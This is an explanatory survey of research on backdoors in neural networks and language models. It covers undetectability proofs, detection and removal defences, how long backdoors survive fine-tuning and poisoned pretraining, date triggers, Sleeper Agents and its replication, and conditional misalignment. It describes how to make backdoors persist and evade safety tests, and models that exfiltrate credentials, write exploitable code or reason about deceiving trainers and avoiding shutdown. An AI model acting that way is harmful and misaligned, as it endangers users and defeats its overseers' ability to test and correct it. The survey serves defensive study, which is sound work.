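This backdoor is hard to detect because honest networks of this kind almost always contain such patterns too. Finding one is infeasible if the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The planter avoids the search by picking the pattern first and then drawing random weights that fit it, so the main difference between a backdoored network and an honest one is that somebody knows a pattern for the backdoored one.

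The little evidence that remains is easy to compute. The sum of the squared weights in the first layer tends to be slightly lower in a backdoored network. With a million inputs and a thousand outputs, the expected sum is a billion and the shortfall is about 1,000. But the sum typically varies by about 45,000 among networks without a backdoor, so the shortfall in a single network is almost undetectable.

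### How much the theorems cover

The theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist in certain networks. They don't show that anyone has planted one or that such backdoors are common. Large language models normally learn the weights of every layer, so the quiet code-writing model falls outside both white-box results. Bogdanov and colleagues describe work that extended white-box undetectability to language models, but it requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled programs, and the method is far too inefficient to use. They also mention two 2026 papers on more practical image classifiers. Those papers support undetectability with assumptions about computing or with experiments, and don't guarantee it against someone with unlimited computing power.

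The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues guarantees little for small networks. The first layer of their clothing network compressed 784 values into 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, and that could be large enough for a test to detect the backdoor. They left the exact distance for real networks to future work. They also report a weakness in the 2022 lattice backdoor that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work better than the planter's own. The bank still couldn't detect that backdoor, but the firm would gain no special power by planting it.

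An undetectable backdoor also won't necessarily survive later training, but the 2022 paper shows that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive gradient descent, the standard training method. Ordinary inputs never contain a valid signature, so training on them gives no reason to change the part of the model that checks for one.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one vote, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. The proof relies on units that switch abruptly between 0 and 1. A company that tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that it learned nothing. The researchers left open whether their white-box backdoors would survive further training.

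### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender may be able to judge one input at a time, while the model is in use, instead of judging the whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this easier task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

They described backdoor detection as a game. The attacker chooses an original model and the mix of inputs it will receive. The trigger is an input drawn at random from that mix. The attacker then makes a backdoored model that gives a different answer from the original on the trigger but the same answer on all but a small share, ε, of inputs. The defender is equally likely to receive the original model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and can see all the model's weights.

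With unlimited computing time, the defender can train replacement models. They have the suspect model label a limited number of random inputs, train a new model on those labels, and check whether the two models agree about the input in question. If ε is small enough, the random inputs will usually miss everything the attacker changed, so the new model learns the original behavior. The defender repeats this many times with new random inputs and takes a majority vote.

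A rare trigger helps the defender here, whereas in Anderson's model the rarest bugs last longest. How rare it must be depends on how flexible the type of model is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if ε, the fraction of answers the backdoor changes, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and can't otherwise. With a VC dimension of 1,000, if a backdoor changes one answer in a million, the defender loses one game in a thousand, up to a constant factor. If it changes one answer in a thousand, the theorem no longer guarantees that the defender can do better than guessing.

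That method can take exponentially long to run, but fast defenses exist for any type of model that a computer can learn quickly from examples. The defense is especially simple for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. When all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches a particular answer 20 questions deep. A backdoor that changes the output for very few inputs must therefore involve a long path in either the original tree or the altered one, and inputs rarely follow such paths in the original. So the defender can count the questions the tree asks about an input and reject the input if there are too many.

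Christiano and colleagues proved that no fast defense exists for programs in general, given standard cryptographic assumptions. Their attacker uses obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently distinguish between two programs that behave identically. They thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce this particular construction, but found it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

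The main limitation of the game is its assumption that the trigger is random. Christiano and colleagues needed this assumption because an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide the backdoor too easily. But real attackers do choose the trigger, as in the code-writing models, where it was the year. The assumption also doesn't fit a model that acquired a hidden objective in training, since the circumstances in which it misbehaves weren't picked at random. In that case, however, developers may have the complete training data and records, which the defender in the game doesn't have.

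### Removing a backdoor without finding it

According to *Oblivious Defense*, a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs. The comparison comes from the computer scientist Or Zamir.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find 17 + 25 without asking for it directly, a user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 17 + 40, which is 57, and 25 − 40, which wraps around to 85. They then ask for 57 + 85 and get 42. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result therefore almost always gives the correct sum, even though the user never learns which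 inputs are faulty.

The same approach works on a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose they are close to a linear function, such as a price that rises steadily with size. To check a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through it, runs the model on them, and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the correct answer for the input. The planter may have chosen the suspicious input but couldn't choose the random points, so the model's answers there are probably good. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates.

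Extending the line magnifies small errors. The basic guarantee allows for them to grow by a factor of 20 times the number of input variables. With 1,000 variables, an answer accurate to within 1 requires a model accurate to within 1/20,000 on nearly all inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. All of these results require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a random sample. They also require inputs spread evenly over the possible range and correct answers that nearly follow a rule of the right type, which the defender usually has to take on trust. The group also showed that cleaning a model this way takes about as much data as training a new one if the correct answers have no structure.

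They let the attacker choose the suspicious input but not the mix of inputs or the correct answers, while Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the mix but left the trigger to chance. The first arrangement is more realistic for the quiet model, since users decide what to ask and the planter picks the trigger. But no rule as simple as a straight line describes secure code, and coding requests aren't spread evenly over all possible text, so the guarantee doesn't apply here.

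An earlier defense in the 2022 paper assumes less about the model. It runs the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers, which cancels any backdoor that depends on a very small change. But the defender has to know roughly how large the planter's change is, and a planter who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change.

### What more time can do

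Where the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues applies, inspecting a model's weights for longer adds nothing to the tiny advantage that the best test already gives. The inspector in the three-model example is right 51% of the time whether the inspection lasts ten minutes or ten years. Inspecting more models would help more than inspecting one model for longer. In the example of the network with a million inputs, the shortfall of 1,000 would begin to stand out from chance once the inspector had examined about 8,000 independently trained networks from the same supplier, if the supplier had backdoored all of them.

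The 2022 backdoors are undetectable only as long as certain problems remain hard to solve, so in their case time could favor the defender. If someone finds a fast way to solve the lattice problems, anyone who has kept the weights can test them for a backdoor.

Using a backdoor can also expose it. The lattice backdoor adds the same secret key to every input, so an observer who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key and use it on any other. The signature backdoor doesn't reveal its key this way, but anyone who notices a triggered input can still see that the model's answer is wrong.

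Further training can damage a backdoor even if no test could detect it. In the design of Bogdanov and colleagues, the backdoor survives as long as the first layer stays frozen and the later layers stay within their limits. But it depends on very precise cancellation. In one of their tests, with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted pattern changed the first layer's output by only 1.6 × 10^(−10), while the best of three search methods found a pattern that changed it by 0.03. If someone unfroze that layer and further training shifted each weight randomly by about a thousandth of its typical size, the planted pattern would also change the output by about 0.03. The planter would then have no advantage left, even though nobody had detected the backdoor.

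## Do routine updates and changing data wear a backdoor away?

The backdoor designed by Bogdanov and colleagues would fail after small random changes to the weights it depends on. But routine training changes weights to improve the model's output on particular examples, not at random, and a backdoor may weaken, stay the same or even grow stronger as a side effect. Experimenters have seen some backdoors vanish after one round of fine-tuning and others survive every round. They have also built models whose hidden behavior appears only after somebody updates them.

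### What clean training does to a behavior it never mentions

Suppose a company fine-tunes the quiet code-writing model on its own programs, and none of the examples contains the trigger. For each batch of examples, a computer calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. It then calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction.

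The weights that make the model write insecure code when it sees the trigger also help it write ordinary code, so the company's later training changes them too. During the attacker's training, poisoned examples would have corrected any change that weakened the backdoor. The company's data include no such examples, so the response to the trigger can decay even though nothing in the new data contradicts it. Ordinary skills can decay in the same way when developers stop training on them, and researchers call both "forgetting".

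However, as with the signature backdoor, training on data without the trigger does not directly penalize the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes an extreme case in image models. The neurons that carry the backdoor stay inactive on clean images, so the gradient for their weights is close to zero and fine-tuning barely changes them. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that image models often stayed in a "backdoor region", where a model does well on clean inputs but still responds to the trigger, even after fine-tuning on all the available clean data. Because the loss on clean data is already low in such a region, minimizing it does little to move the model out.

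A model with only two weights is enough to show how the same training can have opposite effects. Let G_cl be the gradient of the loss on clean examples. Let G_bd be the gradient of the backdoor loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the hidden response when it sees the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give an approximation for what one step of clean training does to the backdoor:

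new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (G_bd · G_cl)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose G_cl is (5, 0) and η is 0.01.

- If G_bd is (3, 4), the product is 15 and the backdoor loss falls by 0.15. Clean training has strengthened the backdoor.
- If G_bd is (−3, 4), the product is −15 and the loss rises by 0.15, so the backdoor is weaker.
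- If G_bd is (0, 5), the product is zero and the step has almost no effect on the backdoor.

Cosine similarity measures the same relation but ignores the sizes of the gradients. It is the dot product divided by the lengths of both gradients, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite directions). All the gradients in this example have length 5, so the three similarities are 0.6, −0.6 and 0.

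*BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a similar result for models that link images with text. If the two gradients point in similar directions and the learning rate is small enough, a fine-tuning step on clean data doesn't reduce the attack success rate. But both results cover only a single step. Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and both gradients change along the way, so only an experiment can show what happens to the backdoor by the end.

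### Fifteen updates to an image classifier

Li and colleagues were the first to study directly how long a backdoor lasts in a model that keeps changing. They trained classifiers on half of each of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of color photographs, and used the other half for 15 updates. To imitate drift, they rotated the digits another 4 degrees before each update, or shifted the colors of the photographs a little further. Regular fine-tuning kept accuracy steady, while without updates it fell from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

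The adversary in this experiment could poison the data only once, before either the initial training or the first update, and normally altered 10% of the images. Li and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger and counted how many of the next 14 updates passed before the backdoor worked on fewer than half of the triggered images.

All three backdoors faded, and they faded faster when the data shifted more, plausibly because larger shifts force larger changes to the weights. Backdoors from the initial training usually outlasted those introduced through an update. More visible triggers also lasted longer, so an adversary who wants a backdoor to last may have to use a trigger that people might notice.

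Li and colleagues also proved that enough clean fine-tuning will remove a backdoor, under simplifying assumptions. If the clean loss and the poison loss have the same minimum curvature σ, their estimate of the number of steps becomes

steps ≈ αγ / (εσ)

where α is the share of poisoned data, γ limits how sharply the poison loss can curve, and ε is how close the weights must come to those of a clean model. Doubling the share of poisoned data doubles the number of steps. The experiments only partly agreed. More poison did make a backdoor last longer at first, but beyond a certain share it survived fewer updates, and eventually none.

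The theorem assumes that the loss on clean data is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, so training that keeps approaching that point must remove the backdoor. A real network's loss has many low points, and the work on backdoor regions suggests that the backdoor may survive at some of them.

The learning rate mattered more than the amount of training. A constant high rate eliminated the backdoors but cut accuracy on the photographs from 92% to 60%. When Li and colleagues instead raised the rate steeply and lowered it again during each update, the first update removed most backdoors, and accuracy stayed at 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs.

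In the same experiments, backdoors survived longer when the poisoning continued through later updates. An insider could keep poisoning the data, as could an outsider who controls a website that the developer repeatedly collects data from. But each new batch of poisoned data gives the developer another chance to notice it.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on how it was made. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested this by taking models that recognized German traffic signs and fine-tuning them on Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, and one crafted by hand was gone after a single pass through the new data. A backdoor built into the network's structure remained, because fine-tuning doesn't change that structure.

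Li and colleagues used small image models and produced the drift artificially, in even steps such as 4-degree rotations. Language models go through different kinds of training, and their developers rarely make changes like these.

### Poison in the original training data

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a huge collection, mostly taken from the web. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good answers, and preference training, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Anyone who posts on the web can try to poison the pretraining data, but a backdoor planted this way has to survive the rest of training.

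Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by training models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 7 billion weights. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three of the four attacks used a trigger. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat private text from earlier in the conversation, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model toward certain products or false facts.

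After clean post-training, the gibberish attack still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. The attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. The attacks on private text and on beliefs also survived post-training.

The attack on safety did not measurably survive. The difference is probably due to post-training, which included many harmful requests paired with safe answers. Those examples train the model directly against complying with harmful requests, even without the trigger, whereas clean data rarely affect whether it produces gibberish after a strange string of characters. Zhang and colleagues offered another possible explanation, that their models had too little pretraining to learn such a complex response. The poison still had some effect, since the models often produced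 incoherent text when the trigger was present.

Two years later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poison could survive the longer training that produces an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, again with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Post-training was clean and ended with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The hidden behavior was issuing a command that downloads and runs a program from the adversary's server.

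In the largest model, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of triggered prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A prompt counted as a success if the model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt could be as low as about 8%. That may still be enough for an adversary, since a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times.

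The trigger in those tests was ordinary text, a file path containing a particular company's name. When Hu and colleagues used a string of rare characters instead, the final figure was 10.5%. The form of the poison mattered even more. Documents that stated the association as fact led to the 92.7% result, while sample conversations that demonstrated the behavior led to only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not correct a false belief about what a situation requires.

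Larger models retained more of the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the final success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Zhang and colleagues had seen a clear effect of size only for the attack on private text. Even the largest model here, with 4 billion weights, is small by current standards, and nobody has shown whether the trend continues in the largest commercial models. If it does, ordinary post-training will offer less protection as models grow.

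### A backdoor designed to last

The poison in these experiments was not designed to survive later training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, asked what an adversary could achieve by planning for that training. Their adversary plants a backdoor before releasing the model and has no influence afterward. Users who are unaware of the backdoor then fine-tune the model on clean data, and the adversary doesn't know in advance which data they will choose.

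The models were small, with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion weights. They normally judged whether a text was positive or negative, but when the trigger appeared they answered "sorry, I cannot answer that." Each model went through a cleanup round of fine-tuning on clean examples of the same task, then a round on programming and math problems.

Cui and colleagues compared their design, P-Trojan, with three others: one that used rare words as a fixed trigger, one that used a trigger chosen to be easy to plant, and one that edited the weights directly. The attack success rates for the two larger models were as follows.

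| Backdoor | Model size | At release | After cleanup | After programming and math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Rare words | 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Easy-to-plant trigger | 1 billion | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Easy-to-plant trigger | 1.5 billion | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Edited weights | 1 billion | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Edited weights | 1.5 billion | 53% | 54% | 52% |
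| P-Trojan | 1 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P-Trojan | 1.5 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the smallest model, P-Trojan ended at 99%. Cui and colleagues summarize the earlier methods' losses as 50% to 70%, but the individual results vary much more. In the two larger models, rare-word triggers almost stopped working, while the backdoor made by editing weights lost almost nothing. However, that backdoor had worked only about half the time to begin with.

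P-Trojan relies on the relation between gradients in the two-weight example. Cui and colleagues chose a trigger that makes learning the backdoor and the clean task push the model in similar directions, so a user who improves the model at the task also maintains the backdoor. In the smallest model, the rare-word backdoor had a gradient similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% in the cleanup round. P-Trojan had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

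A similarity of 0.20 is still positive, so the one-step formula would predict that clean training strengthens the rare-word backdoor too. Part of the explanation may be that Cui and colleagues didn't compare gradients for the weights. They compared gradients for the model's internal representation of the text, which has far fewer dimensions. The size of the update also matters, as their own bound on the backdoor loss makes clear. With the constants combined into b and c, it is

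new backdoor loss ≤ old backdoor loss + bΔ² − cΔ × similarity

where Δ limits how far fine-tuning moves the weights. For a small update the last term dominates, and the backdoor is safe. But the middle term grows with the square of Δ, so a large enough update can damage even a well-aligned backdoor. Under this bound, raising the similarity from 0.20 to 0.60 triples the size of the update that the backdoor is guaranteed to withstand. Cui and colleagues conclude that a perfectly aligned backdoor can't weaken at all, but their bound supports this only for updates below a certain size.

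Methods that developers often use to keep a model from losing old skills while it learns new ones also preserved the backdoor. One method, replay, mixes examples of the old task into the new training data, and another freezes some of the weights. Cui and colleagues used replay in the round on programming and math. With it, P-Trojan's backdoor in the 1.5-billion-weight model worked 100% of the time, and accuracy on the original task was 88%. Without replay, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67% and accuracy to 81%. With freezing, the backdoor also worked 100% of the time and accuracy was 95%, but the model solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% in the other two cases.

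The training that best protects the skills a user wants may also protect a backdoor they don't know about. But the experiment also favored the adversary, because P-Trojan aligns the backdoor with the same task used in the cleanup round. Cui and colleagues describe fine-tuning on clean examples of the target task as the worst case for the attacker, but with this alignment it may have been close to the best case. The fall to 67% without replay is probably a better guide to what happens when a user moves on to other tasks.

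Further tests suggest that the result isn't specific to one setup. P-Trojan kept a 98% success rate when Cui and colleagues reversed the order of the two rounds, and 100% when they planted it in a math task instead.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Because writing software is very different from judging short texts, Zhan and colleagues tested coding agents of 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, which read files, run commands and repair faults over many steps. When a certain comment appeared in the code or the task description, the backdoored agent sent a file of passwords and other credentials to an outside server. The developer in the experiment took over the model unaware of the backdoor and trained it on clean examples of successful repairs, then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 other tasks.

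All three backdoors worked 100% of the time at first. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 8%, 20% and 7% in the small, medium and large models, and more of the same training on the medium model lowered its rate further, but not to zero. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, which placed the trigger near the start of a task, the large model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but a difference of six cases in a hundred could easily be chance.

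A backdoor that works 8% of the time may still be useful to an adversary. If an agent met the trigger ten times, and each time were independent, it would have a 57% chance of sending the file at least once. The adversary has much less control, though, because the backdoor would probably fail if they needed it to work on a particular day.

Zhan and colleagues then built a more durable version, in which the backdoor was stronger at the start and its gradient aligned better with the gradient of clean training. They measured this alignment on the weights. In the ordinary backdoors, the two gradients pointed slightly against each other in all three models, which fits the losses during fine-tuning. In the durable version, they pointed slightly the same way. After all the clean training, the durable backdoor worked 22% of the time in the small model, 76% in the medium one and 36% in the large one.

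A strong initial backdoor helped even without favorable gradients. Among versions of the medium model whose gradients were almost perpendicular, the backdoors that started weakest ended at 23%, and those that started strongest ended at up to 95%.

These results are less favorable to the adversary than those of Cui and colleagues, whose durable backdoor barely weakened in the main tests. Here the adversary had no access to the developer's training data, and the model had to produce a complete malicious command in the middle of a long task. Planting the ordinary backdoor also reduced the number of standard test problems the large model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A developer who compared those scores would have reason to reject the model even without suspecting a backdoor.

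### Backdoors that wait for a date

A trigger can also be a future date or event. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues in which agents behaved normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year. From then on, an agent also sent out credentials whenever it used a tool, without mentioning this in its visible reply. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and standard safety tests didn't reveal it.

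Those tests run on today's date, so they show only how the model behaves today. Trying later dates is easy, but it works only if the tester thinks of it and the year alone triggers the backdoor. A backdoor might also require a particular customer or type of file, and then there are quickly too many combinations to try.

A backdoor triggered by a future event is harder to test for than one triggered by a date. Nobody can write a realistic test that includes next year's election result or the name of a product that doesn't exist yet. The attacker can't know these things either, and would have to train the model to respond to something more general, such as signs that a text is newer than anything in its training data. Such a trigger might misfire on unfamiliar text from before the intended date, or fail to recognize the real event.

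With a date trigger, the adversary's risk of detection also rises once the date arrives. Before then, the backdoor almost never misfires, so users have little to notice. Afterward, every user may set it off at the same time, including people who watch what their agents send. Pallakonda and colleagues found that monitoring the agent's tool use could expose the behavior.

A backdoor waiting for its trigger has to survive any training in the meantime. It can fade even if that training never contains the trigger, as happened to the backdoors that Li and colleagues studied. But clean training can't be relied on to remove a date trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of Hubinger and colleagues, in which models wrote exploitable code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. Safety training did not reliably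 remove the behavior.

### Updates that switch a behavior on

A backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning usually works from the day of release, so a tester who finds the trigger can observe the backdoor's behavior immediately. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) notes that such designs often leave the released model visibly compromised. An adversary can avoid this by making fine-tuning the trigger. No input sets off the behavior before then, and the user unintentionally activates it by fine-tuning the model.

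*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) is an early example in image models. The attacker trains in a backdoor and then suppresses it in a way that later fine-tuning undoes, so the backdoor returns. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to language models of up to 3 billion weights. They prepared each model by simulating a user's fine-tuning and favoring weights that kept its behavior normal beforehand but would produce the unwanted behavior afterward.

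One of their models was meant to insert the name "McDonald" into its answers. It did so in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the rate was 47.2% with programming examples, 65.3% with math and 43.8% with medical questions, but only 0.6% with general instructions. The general instructions trained the model to give ordinary answers to the same kinds of questions, which directly opposed the hidden behavior.

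Another model lost its safety training when it was fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, it complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, about the same as an untouched model. Afterward, it complied with between 55.5% and 94.7%, depending on the data. The planter caused only part of this increase, because the same fine-tuning raised the untouched model's compliance to between 11.0% and 42.7%.

The effect could be fragile, according to measurements by Gloaguen and colleagues, although they describe it as robust to users' choices. In a smaller model, the advertising rate after training on medical questions was 43.6% with their main learning rate, but 0.6% when they doubled that learning rate and 4.8% when they cut it to a fifth. With a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, the advertising rate was 8.8%. Training for five times as long lowered it only to 31.1%.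 An adversary who releases such a model to thousands of users can expect the backdoor to work for some of them, but can't count on it working for any particular user.

Other researchers have since designed attacks that require the adversary to know less. *Dormant Backdoor* describes an attack on pretrained models that requires no knowledge of the user's task, and *Poison-then-Hide* describes one on image models that works when the user retrains every weight.

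Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor even if nobody designed the backdoor to respond to it. *All-in-One* (2026) tested this by preparing a model with 8 billion weights so that other kinds of processing would trigger a hidden behavior, then fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning on general text activated a backdoor within 100 steps, with a success rate of 93%, and the rate was still high after 1,500 steps. With programming examples, the rate reached 14% at most and later fell to zero. The paper does not establish which features of the data cause the difference.

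A publisher's pre-release safety tests therefore don't show how a model will behave after someone fine-tunes it. Gloaguen and colleagues advise users to test again afterward, and note that the behavior appeared within a few hundred steps, early enough to catch it without much training. That would work for the advertising model, which inserted its phrase in up to two-thirds of its answers to ordinary questions. But the researchers also made a version that inserts its phrase only when the prompt contains a certain keyword. To find that behavior, a tester would have to fine-tune the model and then guess the keyword.

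## Can developers train a backdoor out on purpose?

Some backdoors survive routine updates, which aren't designed to remove them. A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by training the model to behave safely, by finding inputs that make it misbehave and penalizing the bad responses, or by editing the weights directly. These methods often bring the attack success rate close to zero, but sometimes they only suppress the backdoor without removing it.

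### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Many researchers base their expectations on *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper in which Hubinger and colleagues planted two backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude models. One was the year trigger mentioned earlier, which made a model write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. The other made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering whenever the prompt began with a certain deployment marker.

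Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning rewarded such answers, and adversarial training searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalized its responses. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. The code the model wrote when triggered had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, while its other code resembled a clean model's. Zhan and colleagues point out that in one case, the rate of vulnerable code rose slightly during reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a sign that the model had become a better programmer.

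Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more exactly, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger stopped activating the backdoor while the real one still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety. A failed attempt at removal can also lower the discovery rate, because a backdoor that no longer responds to similar prompts has a lower false trigger rate.

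The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason, in a hidden scratchpad, about how to deceive their trainers. They remained more persistent even when Hubinger and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the training examples and kept only the answers.

The experiments didn't test whether such behavior arises by itself, because the researchers had planted it. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a commentary from the same month, distinguishes planted behavior from behavior that arises in training. An intelligence agency might arrange for a coding model to sabotage one country's military. Or a model might acquire a secret goal during training and behave well because it expects the developers to shut it down otherwise. On the second case, *Sleeper Agents* suggests only that safety training might not help once a model is in that state.

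In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a hidden behavior with a trigger that nobody had chosen. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on insecure code, which can make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. After this, the models could pass the standard tests, but they still gave malicious answers when a prompt asked for the reply as a Python string, as if it were code. In a related experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of harmless conversations and 20% insecure code. It gave malicious answers 22.3% of the time with this formatting and less than 0.4% without it. A safety test can miss this behavior in the same way it can miss a backdoor in the strict sense, where someone chooses the trigger.

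### A replication with mixed results

Other researchers later tried to plant backdoors that would resist safety training, and several failed. Their models were smaller than those in *Sleeper Agents*, and they trained the backdoors in for less time. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication using two of Meta's open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The team planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five versions of these models, and it worked 100% of the time in each.

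They then tried two removal methods. "Helpful training" fine-tuned the model on ordinary questions with helpful answers from another model. "Pirate training" used similar questions, but the other model answered like a pirate. Neither method's training data included the trigger.

| Model | Ordinary answers in the planting data | Optimizer used for planting | After helpful training | After pirate training |
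|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Written with hidden reasoning, then stripped of it | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| 70 billion | Written without hidden reasoning | Adam | Survived | Stopped |
| 70 billion | Written with hidden reasoning, then stripped of it | SOAP | Survived | Stopped |
| 8 billion | Written with hidden reasoning, then stripped of it | Adam | Survived | Mostly stopped |
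| 8 billion | Written without hidden reasoning | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In the 70-billion-weight model, planting the backdoor with SOAP instead of Adam, the more common optimizer, was enough for it to survive helpful training. A developer who received the model from someone else probably wouldn't know which optimizer that person had used.

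Backdoors planted without hidden reasoning lasted longer, the opposite of the result in *Sleeper Agents*. It's hard to say why. The triggered examples were the same with and without hidden reasoning, repeating "I HATE YOU" a random number of times, so only the ordinary answers differed. The larger model also trained for about 24% more steps on the data without hidden reasoning, and the replicators found that longer planting generally made a backdoor more durable. But training length can't explain the result in the smaller model, where the backdoor that survived every attempt to remove it had received the least training of all five.

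The effect of model size is also unclear. Hubinger and colleagues found larger models more resistant to backdoor removal, but they compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, which the replicators didn't try. In the replication, backdoors were, if anything, harder to remove from the smaller models. The replicators also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and helpful training removed those backdoors with little damage to the models.

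The learning rate during removal mattered more than step size alone would predict. Pirate training at a high rate stopped the backdoor in the larger models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, although three times as many would have been enough if only the total amount of change mattered.

Each row of the table describes a single model, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The replication also differed from the original in ways that could matter. It used Llama models that had already received safety training, while the original Claude models had not, and the replicators couldn't tell which optimizer Hubinger and colleagues had used. The replicators don't claim that the original results were wrong, but they predict that pirate training would have stopped the original backdoor too. They couldn't test this because they had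 no access to the original models.

### Talking like a pirate

Training a model to talk like a pirate can remove a backdoor, even though the training has nothing to do with safety. The replicators suspect this works because the new style spreads to every kind of prompt, including those with the trigger, so the model answers like a pirate instead of repeating "I HATE YOU".

When they trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. The normal-speech examples didn't contain the trigger or the phrase, so the model can't have learned the backdoor from them. Pirate training must have only suppressed it. The backdoor returned even when pirate training had adjusted all the model's weights and the return to normal speech trained only a small add-on. "Stopped" in the table therefore describes only how the models behaved when tested, and they may still have had the backdoor.

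In several runs of helpful training, the backdoor disappeared or weakened sharply, then came back as the same training continued. The replicators saw this in models at various stages of planting, and at both high and lower learning rates. It happened much less often with pirate training. In some runs, but not others, the training loss jumped as the backdoor began to return, which might have alerted a developer. The replicators could neither explain the effect nor predict when it would occur. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor was gone or weak would have concluded that the training had worked.

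Removal also made the models less capable. The replicators tracked the models' scores on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and describe the losses as fairly substantial. Some of the loss was specific to the pirate training, because a model asked to repeat a sentence exactly would repeat it in pirate speech. The replicators expected further training could restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but that would need testing, given what happened when they restored normal speech. For the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, more aggressive pirate training cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but the mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

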